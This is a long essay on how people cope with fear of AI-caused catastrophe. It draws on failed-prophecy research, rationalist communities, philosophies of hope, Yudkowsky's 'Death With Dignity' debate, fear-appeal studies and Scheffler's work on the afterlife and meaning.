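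Riecken's behaviour on the night itself is even more damaging. The group called him Brother Henry and thought he had special spiritual importance. When the saucers failed to arrive, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. Charles Laughead, a doctor who had lost his job for promoting the prophecy, followed him. Riecken asked for help with his doubts, and Laughead replied that he had given up almost everything and "can't afford to doubt". Riecken then went back in and announced that his doubts had gone. Martin brightened and began to write the message that called off the flood. Laughead's reply illustrates cognitive dissonance well, but Riecken, one of the psychologists, had prompted it.

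Kelly's argument that belief in the prophecy died is weaker. Much of his evidence is that Martin and the Laugheads never promoted it in their later writings, but people can also be silent about something because it embarrasses them. He found no record that either of the Laugheads formally recanted. Charles Laughead later suggested that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted", which sounds more like reinterpreting the prophecy than giving it up.

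Martin and the Laugheads also went on believing in messages from aliens. In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas says that their commitment to UFO beliefs deepened, and that Kelly should have paid more attention to this. Kelly answers that the psychologists were testing belief in a particular prophecy. They didn't expect the Millerites, who thought Christ would return in 1844, to give up Christianity when he failed to appear. Kelly is right about what the book set out to test. But Martin dropped a prediction and kept the worldview that had produced it, which also matters for understanding how believers cope with failure.

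The theory of cognitive dissonance doesn't depend on Martin's group either. In *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism*, Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones (2026) point to thousands of later experiments and say that the theory never predicted that belief would always grow stronger or last for ever. They have worked on the theory, so they have a reason to defend it. A large replication published in 2024 had mixed results. People who wrote an essay against their own opinion moved towards the essay's view, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts a larger shift when people have more choice about writing the essay, but the study didn't find one. The theory's defenders reply that people in the low-choice group still felt fairly free.

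### After a prediction fails

Dawson (1999) reviewed the research on failed prophecies in *When Prophecy Fails and Faith Persists* and concluded that many groups survive them. Kelly (2025) argues in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* that groups most commonly end after a prophecy fails, and that scholars have missed this because surviving groups are easier to find. Suppose 100 groups predict the end of the world and 80 of them collapse when it doesn't come. A scholar who arrives ten years later and finds all 20 survivors but only five of the collapsed groups will think that 80 per cent of groups survive.

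Some groups reported to have survived had in fact collapsed. Kelly found that Dawson had counted a Canadian group as a survivor even though Dawson's own source mentioned its collapse. Another influential review listed five groups as survivors, but two of them had fallen apart at once and a third had lost a great many members.

Other studies don't support the claim that failed prophecies lead to more recruiting. Researchers found no such increase in a Pentecostal group in the early 1960s. A Baha'i splinter group that had predicted a catastrophe lost members and enthusiasm. Jehovah's Witnesses made less effort to win converts after their predictions failed, though they are still a large religion. Kelly thinks groups do better if their prophecy rests on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, than on one person's revelations.

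It is reasonable to say that some groups survive a failed prediction and that people may hold on to the prediction for days or reinterpret it, but not that groups usually become more fervent.

People worried about AI seldom meet the third of Festinger's conditions, because events can't refute a p(doom) with no date. Even with a date, someone can reasonably keep most of her belief. Suppose Helen thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe by the end of 2030, a 40 per cent chance that it comes later, and a 10 per cent chance that it never comes. If humanity reaches 2031 safely, only the last two possibilities remain, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 90 per cent to 40 ÷ (40 + 10) = 80 per cent. If she and her friends all still say 90, they have ignored the good news. An investor who expects huge profits by 2030 and doesn't see them should lower his expectations in the same way.

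### What members gain

Most of what rationalists do together is unremarkable. Brennan describes plenty of gossip and quarrels, but also mutual support and summer barbecues with vegan food. One interviewee, Mike Blume, was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined. He became a member of Benton House, the first rationalist group house, and the community helped him learn useful skills and become less depressed and more stable. On tired mornings he told himself that the entire future depended on his getting out of bed and learning to code. He now works as a programmer and donates to AI safety and global health charities.

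The cause also gave Blume a reason to use his new skills. He now thinks nobody could keep up that intensity forever, but it came at a good time for him. Someone else from a similar group recalled learning to drive and getting a first programming job. Another recalled writing posts for LessWrong, helping someone immigrate and once scrambling about thirty eggs in a wok.

Members can also speak openly about being afraid. A woman who tells her colleagues at an insurance company that she may not live to see 2040 will probably get an awkward silence. Among people who share her expectations, she can say this over dinner, and someone may answer that they felt the same last month. Beth Singler's study of LessWrong could have missed this kind of comfort because she read the forum without taking part.

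### High-demand groups

A high-demand group asks for much of its members' time and loyalty, and often for control over their private lives. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small rationalist groups with very strange beliefs, though some of these groups did no obvious harm. Brennan interviewed ten people connected with such groups, and others who knew the community in its early years. The interviewees included Brennan's former partners and the father of Brennan's child's best friend. Because of these ties, people probably told Brennan things they wouldn't have told a stranger, but Brennan may also have found it harder to judge them harshly.

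Leverage Research, an independent research organisation, wanted a complete theory of human psychology. Its researchers examined each other's minds in sessions that could last six hours or more, and some had panic attacks. They began to use "demons" as a metaphor for mental processes that they thought could pass from one person to another. Some later took the idea much more literally, and rival factions fought each other through occult rituals. The organisation housed and fed many of its researchers, who also dated each other and received therapy there, and some felt helpless when they left.

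Parts of Leverage worked quite well, such as a team that helped to launch a cryptocurrency. Brennan noticed that other groups also usually stayed healthy when they tried to achieve something in the outside world, while the ones that went wrong spent their days discussing psychology and each other. Programmers can test their work by checking whether the program runs, but a ten-hour conversation about who ate the last chip has no such test and can end with any conclusion. Leverage's teams also kept their work secret from each other, so the healthier teams couldn't warn the rest.

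Many academics think that isolation, lack of sleep and manipulation cause the harm in such groups, and that the beliefs are mostly excuses. Most of Brennan's interviewees blamed the beliefs instead. They know what the groups were like from the inside, but they may also prefer to blame an idea rather than a person for misleading them.

Even if they are right, fear of AI was only one of the ideas involved. Leverage's main theory was about psychology, and another group, a camp at the Burning Man festival, took much of its philosophy from a role-playing game. Brennan thinks AI mattered mostly because of the stakes. Someone who expects AI to cause human extinction may feel that only AI safety work is worth doing, but many people lack the skills for it. Someone who blames this on her depression or poor concentration may submit to almost anything that promises a cure.

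Some people left the same organisation with good memories and others with terrible ones. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows many members of such groups, thinks this depends a lot on whether they felt secure enough to object or leave. Someone who would lose her home, job and therapist all at once probably can't walk out of a six-hour session, while a woman with savings and a sister nearby can.

One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, but are dysfunctional in more interesting ways. That may well be true, since abusive workplaces are common and a newspaper is much more likely to write about one where people talk about demons. Nobody seems to have compared how often rationalist groups and other groups become dysfunctional.

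### Violence

The exception that has attracted the most attention is the Zizians, a loose group of vegan anarchist transhumanists whom Brennan connects with six violent deaths. Brennan attributes the violence mainly to an obscure version of decision theory, under which people should always escalate when threatened. Brennan admits that this is partly guesswork, because the group has no former members to interview. Someone familiar with the group said its members felt that every action had enormous meaning, so a gunfight with police could seem no more extraordinary than an argument about the dishes.

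Expecting AI to destroy humanity is a very poor predictor of violence. More than a quarter of the voters in The Argument's poll thought extinction was likely, and almost none of the people who think so will ever hurt anyone because of it. Followers of the Zizians' decision theory could treat any serious threat as a reason to fight, whether or not it came from AI. Brennan suggests that rationalists should talk more about acts, such as murder, that they would refuse to commit however good the argument for them seemed.

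### Frightened by the group, or comforted by it

A community could make its members more distressed. Someone whose colleagues, housemates and friends all work on AI safety may still be discussing extinction long after work. If the people she admires treat other careers as pointless, failing to get a job in the field will hurt more. Brennan asks rationalists not to treat people this way.

But many members were unhappy before they joined. Brennan says that most members of the dysfunctional groups were in a precarious position, and some were mentally ill, out of work or cut off by their families. So a high rate of distress in such a group is partly due to who joined. On the other hand, surveys of members miss people who left because the group harmed them so much.

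The effect probably also depends on whether a person was afraid before they met the community. Suppose Omar had never thought about AI until a friend took him to a rationalist meeting, and he now sleeps badly. The community may comfort him, but it also gave him the fear. Now suppose Grace read Coxon's posts, panicked, and could find nobody who would talk about them. For her, the same meeting may be pure relief. There are probably more people like Grace since the warnings of 2026 reached a large audience, although their belief is less isolating now that so many voters share it.

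Researchers could learn more from AI safety fellowships, which usually have more applicants than places. If a programme chose at random among applicants of similar quality, researchers could compare the sleep and mood of those it accepted and those it turned down. They would have to wait a year or so, because rejection itself is upsetting. They would also need to ask about money, since having a salary could improve a fellow's sleep.

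## Hope, and whether it helps people act

Friends who believe the same frightening forecast can make it easier to live with, but many people find they also need hope to keep working against the danger. Others distrust hope because they think a hopeful person will overlook bad news or leave the work to somebody else. Both sides could be right if they mean different things by "hope".

### Wanting something and thinking it possible

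The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017) describes the standard philosophical account, in which people hope for something if they want it and believe it is possible but not certain. Someone who knows that humans can't fly may wish to fly but doesn't hope to. The account sets no minimum probability.

But two people can meet these conditions even if only one seems to hope. Philosophers often discuss two cancer patients, Alan and Bess, who join a trial of a drug that has less than a 1 per cent chance of curing them. Both know the odds, and their desire to live is equally strong. The hope of being the lucky one keeps Bess going, while Alan dwells on how slim his chances are. The standard account gives no reason to call Bess more hopeful than Alan.

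Ariel Meirav, who raised this objection in 2009, thinks people hope when they see whatever controls the outcome, such as nature, fate or God, as good, and despair when they don't. This fits people who feel calmer about AI because they trust the companies building it. But people hope to win lotteries without thinking the draw is good, and a campaigner can consider every AI company reckless and still hope that a law will stop them.

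Andrew Chignell points to attention instead. Bess focuses on the cure as possible, while Alan focuses on it as improbable. That describes them well, though Bess may focus on the cure this way because she already has hope.

In *How We Hope*, Adrienne Martin argues that hope involves two elements besides desire and belief. A hopeful person regards the chance as good enough to permit certain activities, such as making plans, daydreaming about success or working towards it. She also treats her desire for the outcome as a reason to do these things. Bess might plan a holiday for next summer, while Alan, who agrees with her about the odds, thinks such plans are silly. On this account, two people can differ in hope without either misjudging the probability.

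In Philip Pettit's rival account, hoping means acting as if the outcome had a good chance, whatever one believes the odds to be. Adrienne Martin replies that hopeful people usually accept the odds as they are and consider them good enough to justify trying. The difference would matter to someone campaigning for a treaty on superintelligence. She may not prepare for the treaty's failure if she acts as if it were likely to succeed, whereas if she thinks a 5 per cent chance is worth a year's work, she can also spend some of that year on a fallback.

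Critics say Adrienne Martin's account makes hope too reflective, because people can hope while thinking they shouldn't. A researcher may be convinced that planning for old age is pointless and still catch himself daydreaming about seaside cottages. Michael Milona and Katie Stockdale therefore treat hope as more like an emotion, with a feeling of its own. Defining hope as treating a possibility as a reason to act or plan also excludes such daydreams, but it focuses on the kind of hope most likely to affect what people do.

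Hope can be unreasonable in two ways. The evidence may not support the belief that the outcome is possible, or hoping may get in the way of what the person wants to achieve. Some philosophers add that hope is reasonable only if the outcome is probable enough. Luc Bovens thinks hope can be worth having even when it changes nothing, because imagining a good future is pleasant and is part of loving somebody. A grandmother who can do nothing about AI may still reasonably hope that her grandchildren grow old.

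### A good that nobody can describe yet

All these accounts assume that people know what they are hoping for. The philosopher Jonathan Lear's *Radical Hope* (2006) is about Plenty Coups, a chief of the Crow people in the American West, who hoped without knowing what for. He told a biographer that when the buffalo went away his people's hearts fell to the ground, and that "after this nothing happened".

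Lear takes this to mean that the Crow had lost the way of life that gave their actions meaning. A warrior could no longer be brave in the old sense once he lived on a reservation and tribal warfare had ended. As a boy, Plenty Coups had dreamed of a storm that felled every tree but one. That tree was the home of a chickadee, a bird that learns by listening to others. He came to have what Lear calls radical hope, a hope that the Crow would survive and find a good way to live if they too learned by listening, though he couldn't say what that way of life would be.

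The French philosopher Gabriel Marcel had a similar idea. He thought a sick man who hopes to be well by a particular date risks despair if he is still ill when it passes. The man would be safer, Marcel thought, if he realised that not everything is lost without a cure. Marcel believed that such hope ultimately depends on faith in God.

Such general hope is hard to disappoint, so it may last, but it gives people little guidance. Plenty Coups had more specific guidance, from the chickadee. Radical hope suits some fears about AI better than others. People who expect AI to end their profession, or even human control of the world, could hope for a good life that they can't yet picture. Radical hope is less help to people who expect everyone to die, unless they would take comfort in worthy successors to humanity.

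### Goals, routes and agency

The psychologist C. R. Snyder defined hope in a way that makes it easier to measure. In his theory, a hopeful person has a goal, can think of routes to it, and has a sense of agency, meaning she is determined to use those routes and believes she can. His questionnaire for adults has eight scored statements, four about routes and four about agency.

A student who wants to reduce the risk from AI but can't see a useful route to doing so might benefit from a list of organisations that need her skills. A burnt-out researcher may know several promising routes but have no energy for any of them, so the same list would only make him feel worse.

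Hope as Snyder defines it is close to perceived efficacy, and it leaves out some of what people ordinarily call hope. A patient can hope that a drug will work, for example, even though she can't make it work. His questionnaire also asks about a person's goals in general, so a cheerful and capable engineer could score high while being sure that AI will kill everyone. Researchers would have to ask separately about her hope for humanity.

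### Dying with dignity

Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that people who expect catastrophe should rely on hope. In an essay known as "Death With Dignity", posted on LessWrong on 1 April 2022, he wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment and had almost no chance of surviving. He ended by letting readers treat the post as an April Fool's joke if they preferred, but a colleague later explained that only this ending and the title were jokes.

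Yudkowsky saw that people find it hard to keep working when doubling humanity's chances would only take them "from 0% to 0%". He therefore suggested that they aim to help humanity die with more dignity, which he measured by the odds of survival:

bits of dignity gained = log₂(new odds ÷ old odds)

Doubling the odds of survival gains one bit, however low the odds were. The table shows how much one bit adds to the probability of survival.

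| Chance of survival before | Chance after gaining one bit | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.01 |
| 1% | 1.98% | 0.98 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 |

Accepting death quietly earns none of this dignity, because it does nothing to improve the odds of survival. A researcher who improves those odds by a fraction of a bit has achieved something, even if she still expects to die. Yudkowsky also allowed himself to work less hard. He had made his greatest effort, and partly burned himself out, when survival looked about 50 per cent likely, which is roughly where the same improvement in the odds adds most to the probability.

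He distrusts hope mainly because it tempts people to assume whatever their plans require. Suppose Hassan's plan works only if AI turns out to be easy to control, rival companies agree to wait, and governments act within a year. Each time he meets an obstacle, he tells himself that humanity is doomed unless it goes away, so he may as well assume that it will. If each assumption has a 10 per cent chance of being true given the earlier ones, he is planning for a world with a probability of 0.1 per cent. He will also find it hard to notice opportunities that arise in other ways.

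Yudkowsky also fears that people will use "we're all dead anyway" to excuse reckless schemes. These rarely work, and they take resources from better efforts. He adds that if a dishonest plan is going to fail, there is no reason to give up one's ethics for it.

This doesn't count against Daniel, who thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that people's choices matter and works on AI policy because of that chance. He would make Hassan's mistake only if he forgot the other 90 per cent, for example by lending his savings to a friend who promises to repay him in 2060.

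### Playing to your outs

Many readers thought the phrase "dying with dignity" would undo any good the idea might do. One of the most popular comments under the essay said the goal was emotionally equivalent to giving up. Another reader was in tears, and a third decided to try to solve alignment. The essay clearly discouraged some people and motivated others, though the comments can't show how most readers reacted.

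*Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a LessWrong post by landfish, accepts Yudkowsky's strategy but objects to its name, "death with dignity", which usually refers to terminally ill people ending their lives. It suggests "playing to your outs" instead, a phrase from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is losing badly works out which cards could still save her, her "outs", and plays so that she can win if she draws one. She knows that she will probably lose but, in Adrienne Martin's terms, she takes a small chance as good enough to act on.

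The evidence for the new name was thin. Landfish mentioned a leading alignment researcher who had lost some motivation because Yudkowsky kept saying every plan would fail. Landfish was very confident that "dying with dignity" was personally unhelpful, but much less sure that "playing to your outs" would suit people in general.

Other users pointed out that a card player can know which cards are left in her deck, while nobody knows all the ways AI might turn out well. Someone who wrongly believes only one way remains may take a terrible risk to pursue it. It is also much easier to devise a plan that does great harm than one that solves alignment, so a few people with bad plans could outweigh many with good ones. Landfish replied that violent plans are nearly always stupid, and that too few people were trying to make good plans.

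One defender of "dignity" thought that people can often tell which of two plans is more dignified, even when they can't tell which is more likely to save humanity. For example, warning a company's managers about a dangerous system seems more dignified than staying silent, even if the chance of survival seems to be zero either way. If so, thinking about dignity could help people choose between plans, but it might also draw them to gestures that look noble and achieve nothing.

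### Doubt about the estimate

Some readers worried that the essay gave too little weight to the possibility that Yudkowsky is wrong. One of his colleagues noted in the comments that most people who work full-time on alignment estimate the risk to be far lower than he does.

Someone can think Yudkowsky is probably right without believing that human survival is practically impossible. Suppose Elena thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that he is right, in which case humanity has a 0.01 per cent chance of surviving, and a 10 per cent chance that a more hopeful view is right, in which case humanity has a 50 per cent chance. Her overall estimate of the chance of survival is (0.9 × 0.01%) + (0.1 × 50%), or about 5 per cent.

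Elena can now choose between two projects. The first doubles the odds of survival only if Yudkowsky is right, and the second doubles them only if the hopeful view is right.

| | First project | Second project |
|---|---|---|
| Average bits of dignity | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Increase in her overall chance of survival | 0.009 points | 1.67 points |

If she compares the average number of bits, she will choose the first project, although the second improves humanity's chances about 185 times as much. She can avoid this mistake by starting from her overall estimate of 5 per cent and choosing the project that improves those odds more, which is the second. Yudkowsky's measure therefore works for people who are unsure, provided they apply it to an estimate that already includes their doubts.

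### When fear persuades

Yudkowsky and his critics argued from their own experience. Psychologists have tested more systematically how people respond to alarming messages, mostly using health warnings.

A fear appeal is a message that describes the harm people will suffer unless they follow its advice. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined results from 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. On average, fear appeals improved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations, a modest but useful effect. The average person who received a fear appeal would score higher than about 61 per cent of the comparison group.

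The messages worked better when they included efficacy statements, which assure people that they can do what the message recommends or that doing it will help. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* outlines a popular theory that would explain this, the extended parallel process model. Under this model, people who feel threatened try to control the danger if they feel capable, but try to control their fear if they feel helpless, perhaps by ignoring the message or telling themselves that it is exaggerated.

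Some researchers therefore expected fear appeals without efficacy statements to backfire. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that such messages were weaker but not harmful on average, and they found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. Very frightening messages did no worse than moderately frightening ones. The message mentioned death in 89 of the 248 studies, and the results didn't match the predictions the researchers drew from terror management theory. This is further reason to doubt that the word "dies" in a slogan about AI makes most people stop listening.

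But the analysis can't show that fear itself persuaded anyone, because only 71 of the studies measured how afraid people felt. The others compared more and less frightening messages, which might also have differed in how informative they were.

Experts still disagree about fear appeals. Opponents believe they provoke defensive reactions and work only in rare cases, according to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*. Some of the dispute may come from differences in what researchers measure. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies recorded what people did, and in that study adding a fear appeal did not change how many got a tetanus vaccination.

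### Dire warnings about the climate

Climate change resembles AI risk more than tetanus does, because no individual can prevent it alone. In a 2011 paper, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer argued that dire warnings about the climate can make some people doubt the science. Many people believe the world is basically just, and a catastrophe that kills innocent children conflicts with that belief. They can remove the conflict by deciding the catastrophe isn't real.

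In the first of two experiments, 97 American students read an article about global warming that ended either with devastation or with possible solutions. Students who believed strongly in a just world became more sceptical after the bleak ending. In the second, the researchers gave 45 people recruited online a word puzzle that suggested the world was either just or unjust, then showed them frightening videos. People who had done the "just" version were more sceptical and less willing to reduce their emissions.

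These samples are very small, and the second experiment had only about 22 people in each group. The results justify testing dire messages on people who believe in a just world, but they are a poor basis for advice on how to address the whole public.

In a far larger test, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) compared 11 short exercises suggested by experts with a control condition in 63 countries (*Addressing climate change with behavioral science*). According to *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration*, which describes the data, 83,927 people signed up between July 2022 and July 2023, of whom 59,508 were eligible.

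| Outcome | Most effective exercise | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making it feel closer to the participant's own life | 2.3% |
| Support for climate policies | Writing a letter to a member of a future generation | 2.6% |
| Willingness to share information | Reading about frightening consequences | 12.1% |
| Effort to plant trees | None | None |

To have trees planted, participants had to work through pages of numbers, looking for particular combinations. No exercise made people do more of this tedious task, and several made them do less. They may have felt that they had already done their part, or they may have been tired from the exercise.

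Fear therefore made people more willing to share a message, but it didn't make them work harder. A frightening campaign could look like a great success if judged by social media shares but a failure if judged by trees planted. The exercises also had little effect on people who were already sceptical about climate change, so campaigners shouldn't expect even these small improvements among the people they most want to persuade.

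Telling people about their own part in the problem may not help either. In a later comparison of many strategies, reported in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, giving people information about their carbon footprints did not change their behaviour, although large environmental organisations have promoted this approach for years.

### Constructive hope and denial

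The Swedish psychologist Maria Ojala has studied whether hope about the climate makes young people more or less active. She distinguishes constructive hope from hope based on denial. Teenagers with constructive hope take the problem seriously and trust that they and others can do something about it, while those in denial are hopeful because they think the problem is exaggerated.

For a 2012 paper, Ojala surveyed 723 Swedish teenagers and 381 young adults. Those with more constructive hope did more for the environment, such as saving energy at home, while those with more hope based on denial did less. The link with constructive hope remained after she controlled for values, knowledge, gender and the influence of people around them. Asking only how hopeful they felt would not have separated the two groups.

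But these were surveys, so they can't show that hope made anyone act. A girl who already cycles to school and belongs to an environmental club may become hopeful because she sees other people making an effort. Ojala's results fit the accounts of Snyder and Adrienne Martin, who connect hope with having something to do. But the results don't show that a speaker could make an audience more active by making it more hopeful.

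### From vaccines and trees to AI

The advice to include efficacy statements probably applies to AI, but will be harder to follow. Doctors can tell people how well a vaccine will protect them, whereas a voter who rings her senator about AI gets no such personal protection, and nobody knows how much her call reduces the risk. Campaigners could be more specific by saying, for instance, that a senator backed a bill after several hundred calls, if that is true. They could also emphasise what governments can do, since Americans rate governments' ability to reduce the risk of extinction much higher than a typical citizen's.

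Fear appeals also work better when they recommend a one-time action rather than a repeated one. This is more encouraging for someone who wants signatures on a petition than for someone who wants people to attend weekly meetings or spend ten years on alignment research.

The difference between sharing and effort may be even greater for AI. People who worry about the climate can insulate their homes or fly less, but those who worry about superintelligence have few similar options, so passing on a warning may be the only act that occurs to them. The huge audience for Jacob Coxon's posts shows how far a frightening message can spread, but not how many readers then did anything else.

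People can see floods and fires, and scientists can measure the warming behind them, but nobody can yet observe a misaligned superintelligence. Exercises that make the danger feel closer might therefore have a larger effect on beliefs about AI than on beliefs about climate change. They might also have a smaller effect, because participants would have nothing familiar to imagine. We can't tell from the climate results which is more likely.

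Ojala's distinction is the hardest to apply to AI. Researchers can speak of denial when the subject is climate change, because the evidence for it is overwhelming. An engineer who is hopeful because he thinks the danger from AI is exaggerated may be in denial, or he may have looked at the arguments and reached a reasonable conclusion. If a questionnaire counted his answer as denial, its designers would be assuming that the pessimists are right. They could avoid this by asking what he would do if he came to believe the risk was high.

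All these experiments tested messages for the public or for young people, most of whom had given the subject little thought. Landfish and Yudkowsky were arguing about how to keep experts working for years on a problem they expect not to solve. A training programme could explain the same strategy to each of its fellows under one of the two names, chosen at random, and check a year later how many were still working on the problem and how good their plans were.

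## Meaning and life plans when the future is in doubt

People who take warnings about advanced AI seriously, including those who work on AI safety, still have to decide whether to pay into a pension, finish a degree or have a child. The answers depend partly on how likely a catastrophe is, and partly on which plans would be worth having even if one happened.

### When a forecast doesn't fit a life

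The psychologist Crystal Park (2022) distinguishes two levels of meaning in *Meaning Making Following Trauma*. Global meaning consists of a person's deepest beliefs, such as those about how fair and controllable the world is, and their main goals and sense of purpose. Situational meaning is how they interpret a particular event: how threatening it is, what caused it and whether they can control it. In Park's model, distress comes from the gap between the two, rather than from a person's view of the event alone.

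Clara is a hypothetical 33-year-old architect who designs schools, plays the cello in an amateur quartet and hopes to have a child. She has always assumed that responsible people prevent the worst disasters and that her buildings will outlast her. After a month of reading, she decides that there is a 30 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone before she retires, and that she can do little about it. A colleague who has always thought civilisation was fragile, and who makes few plans, might accept the same figure and be much less upset.

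Clara can narrow the gap by changing her view of the event, which Park calls assimilation. She might learn how widely experts' estimates vary, or compare herself with people who lived through worse. She can also change her global beliefs and goals. She might accept that the world was never as safe as she thought, and care less about whether a school stands for a century and more about whether the children like it next year. Park notes that trauma survivors often give up unrealistic goals and put more effort into attainable ones.

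*Not Too Young to Understand*, a review of how children with cancer find meaning, explains that people facing a long-lasting threat they can't control may change their view of the threat, their wider beliefs, or both. People can also try to change the threat itself. Clara could do this by joining a campaign, though a child with cancer can't cure herself.

Trying to make sense of a threat doesn't always work. Park's earlier review, *Making sense of the meaning literature* (2010), distinguishes the effort to make meaning from the meaning that results. If Clara goes over the same arguments every night and never reaches a new view, she is making the effort without the result. Park links this kind of failure to intrusive thoughts and depression.

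The evidence for the model is patchy. In one study, students described their most stressful experience, and those who felt it had violated their beliefs or goals were more distressed. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Americans were more anxious and depressed the more it had shaken their beliefs. But most researchers have questioned people only once, after the event, and Park acknowledges that few have tested the whole chain from event to recovery.

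Most of this research is also about events that have already happened. A widow knows her husband is dead, whereas Clara may learn next year that the risk is much smaller than she thought. If she has rebuilt her life around the expectation of a catastrophe by then, she will have to rebuild it again. She could also close the gap by deciding AI is perfectly safe, and she would feel better whether or not that was true.

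### Scheffler's two thought experiments

Clara needs to know which of her goals depend on humanity's survival. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler thinks most people have more such goals than they expect. His lectures *The Afterlife* (2012), which he later published in the book *Death and the Afterlife*, use "afterlife" to mean that other people go on living after one's own death.

Scheffler first asks his audience to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after they die. Few people would say that this didn't matter because they wouldn't be there. He expects most to be dismayed and to lose interest in much of what they had been doing.

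Some of the dismay would be grief for friends and relatives who die with the earth. Scheffler's second thought experiment removes that grief. In P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, nobody has had a baby for more than 25 years, so humanity will die out, but no one need die early. James describes an apathy that extends even to sex. Scheffler doesn't insist on every detail, but he finds it plausible that people would stop seeing the point of many activities and become detached from them. He calls this the afterlife conjecture.

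The philosopher Samuel Scheffler concludes that, in some respects, the existence of strangers in the future matters more to us than our own survival. Everybody now alive will be dead before very long, and world leaders don't treat this as a crisis. Yet people would see it as a catastrophe if nobody else were going to be born.

In *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, Altshuler agrees that many projects depend on a human future but objects to this comparison. People have always known they will die, so they choose projects that suit a mortal life. A fair comparison would involve immortals who suddenly learned they were mortal. One who was planning to record the death of every star would surely be devastated. People who learn they will die soon also drop many of their plans. AI threatens Clara with both an early death and the end of humanity.

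### Wolf and Frankfurt reply

The philosopher Susan Wolf agrees that confidence in humanity's future shapes how people see their activities, but she thinks they could manage without that confidence. In her reply, quoted in *Death and the Afterlife* (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews), she expects people to be disoriented at first but sees no good reason why they shouldn't "snap out of it". They could still create beauty, gain wisdom and help each other. *Comments to Death and the Afterlife* (2014), a blogger's summary of the replies, reports that Wolf expects people in a doomed world to be unhappy but still live meaningful lives.

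Wolf uses the example of Alvy Singer, the boy in the film *Annie Hall* who won't do his homework because the universe will end one day. Most people think he should do it anyway. If an ending billions of years away is no excuse, Wolf doesn't see why an ending in eighty years should be one, since Alvy would still have plenty of time to use what he learned.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thinks Scheffler underestimates how many things people value for their own sake, such as music and friendship. A painter can be delighted with a marvellous picture even if nobody will be left to admire it a month after her death. Frankfurt thinks even searching for a cure could be worth the effort without future patients, and that losing the future might help people notice what they value for its own sake.

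Altshuler answers that someone can value paintings without being willing to do the hard work of making another. He imagines Frankfurt alone with a quill and a scroll on an island that will sink soon after his death, and doubts that Frankfurt would bother to write his reply to Scheffler. But because Frankfurt is alone there, the example may show only that writers need readers, and people alive now could be those readers.

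Scheffler and Wolf could both be right, because he mainly predicts how people would react and she mainly argues about how they should. Nobody can test his prediction properly. The many voters who tell pollsters that extinction is likely haven't obviously become apathetic, but they may not fully believe their own answer.

In the thought experiments, extinction is also certain. If the chance of a long future is 70 per cent, a possible cure for cancer still has roughly 70 per cent of its expected benefit, which is enormous. So even someone who accepts everything Scheffler says has no reason to accept the last step of the argument for despair, that nothing she does has a point.

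### What needs a long future

Scheffler thinks a project is especially vulnerable to the loss of a long future if it may take a long time to succeed, or if its value comes from helping many people over a long period. Cancer research is vulnerable for both reasons. Most activities would lose some of their value without a long future, but not all of it.

| Activity | What it would lose without a long future | What it would keep |
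|---|---|---|
| Cancer research | Most of the benefit, since a cure might come too late or help few people | The interest of the work, and any treatments ready soon |
| Designing a school | Decades of use | The pupils who use it in the meantime |
| Raising a child | The child's later life, and the hope of grandchildren | Love, care and the child's own good days |
| Playing music | Future audiences, and a tradition to pass on | The pleasure of playing and listening |
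| Friendship | Plans for growing old together | Almost everything else |
| Relieving severe pain | Almost nothing | The relief |

Scheffler would be less confident about music and friendship than this table suggests. Friends often share other interests, and their friendship could suffer if those came to seem pointless. He also wonders whether even reading a novel or eating an excellent meal would be as rewarding if people no longer saw their lives as part of a continuing history.

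People's reasons for starting something can also differ from their reasons for continuing it. Scheffler expects people in a doomed world to have fewer children. But a father already loves his six-year-old daughter, and he has the same reason as before to comfort her when she wakes in the night.

### Lewis on the atomic bomb

C. S. Lewis gave people afraid of nuclear war advice similar to Wolf's. In *On Living in an Atomic Age* (Lewis, 1948), he pointed out that they were all going to die anyway, and that scientists had merely added one more way for it to happen. He said that if the bomb came, they should be doing "sensible and human things", such as reading, listening to music and bathing the children. A LessWrong user has reposted the essay.

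It is good advice for someone who can do nothing more about the danger, at least today. Most of the activities he lists would be worthwhile even if the world had only a year left. But additional risks still matter even though everyone dies eventually, which is why people wear seat belts. And if Scheffler is right, the end of humanity is worse than a large number of ordinary deaths, because it also prevents later generations from existing.

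The advice is weakest for people who could reduce the threat. Lewis told his readers to live as they would have in the plague years, or as they were already living in an age of syphilis. But by 1948 doctors could cure syphilis with penicillin, because researchers had looked for treatments rather than simply learning to live with infections. An engineer who finds a fault in her company's safety tests should likewise report it before returning to ordinary life.

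Lewis might well have agreed with that, since he listed working among the sensible things to do and described pulling ourselves together as only the first action to take. He also thought that people should never put survival first, even the survival of the species, and that survival was worth having only by honourable and merciful means. That view would rule out violence against AI companies, but not campaigning against them.

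### If everything goes well

Some people worry about what they would do if AI turned out to be safe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* uses the term "ikigai risks" for futures in which people are safe and comfortable but have lost their sense of purpose because AI does everything better. Ikigai is a Japanese word for a person's purpose in life.

A life with little work once seemed attractive. Skidelsky (2024), in *Will Artificial Intelligence replace us?*, recalls that the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that his grandchildren's generation would need to work only three hours a day. Skidelsky himself thinks machines made people more fully human in the past but will probably do the opposite as they overtake human abilities.

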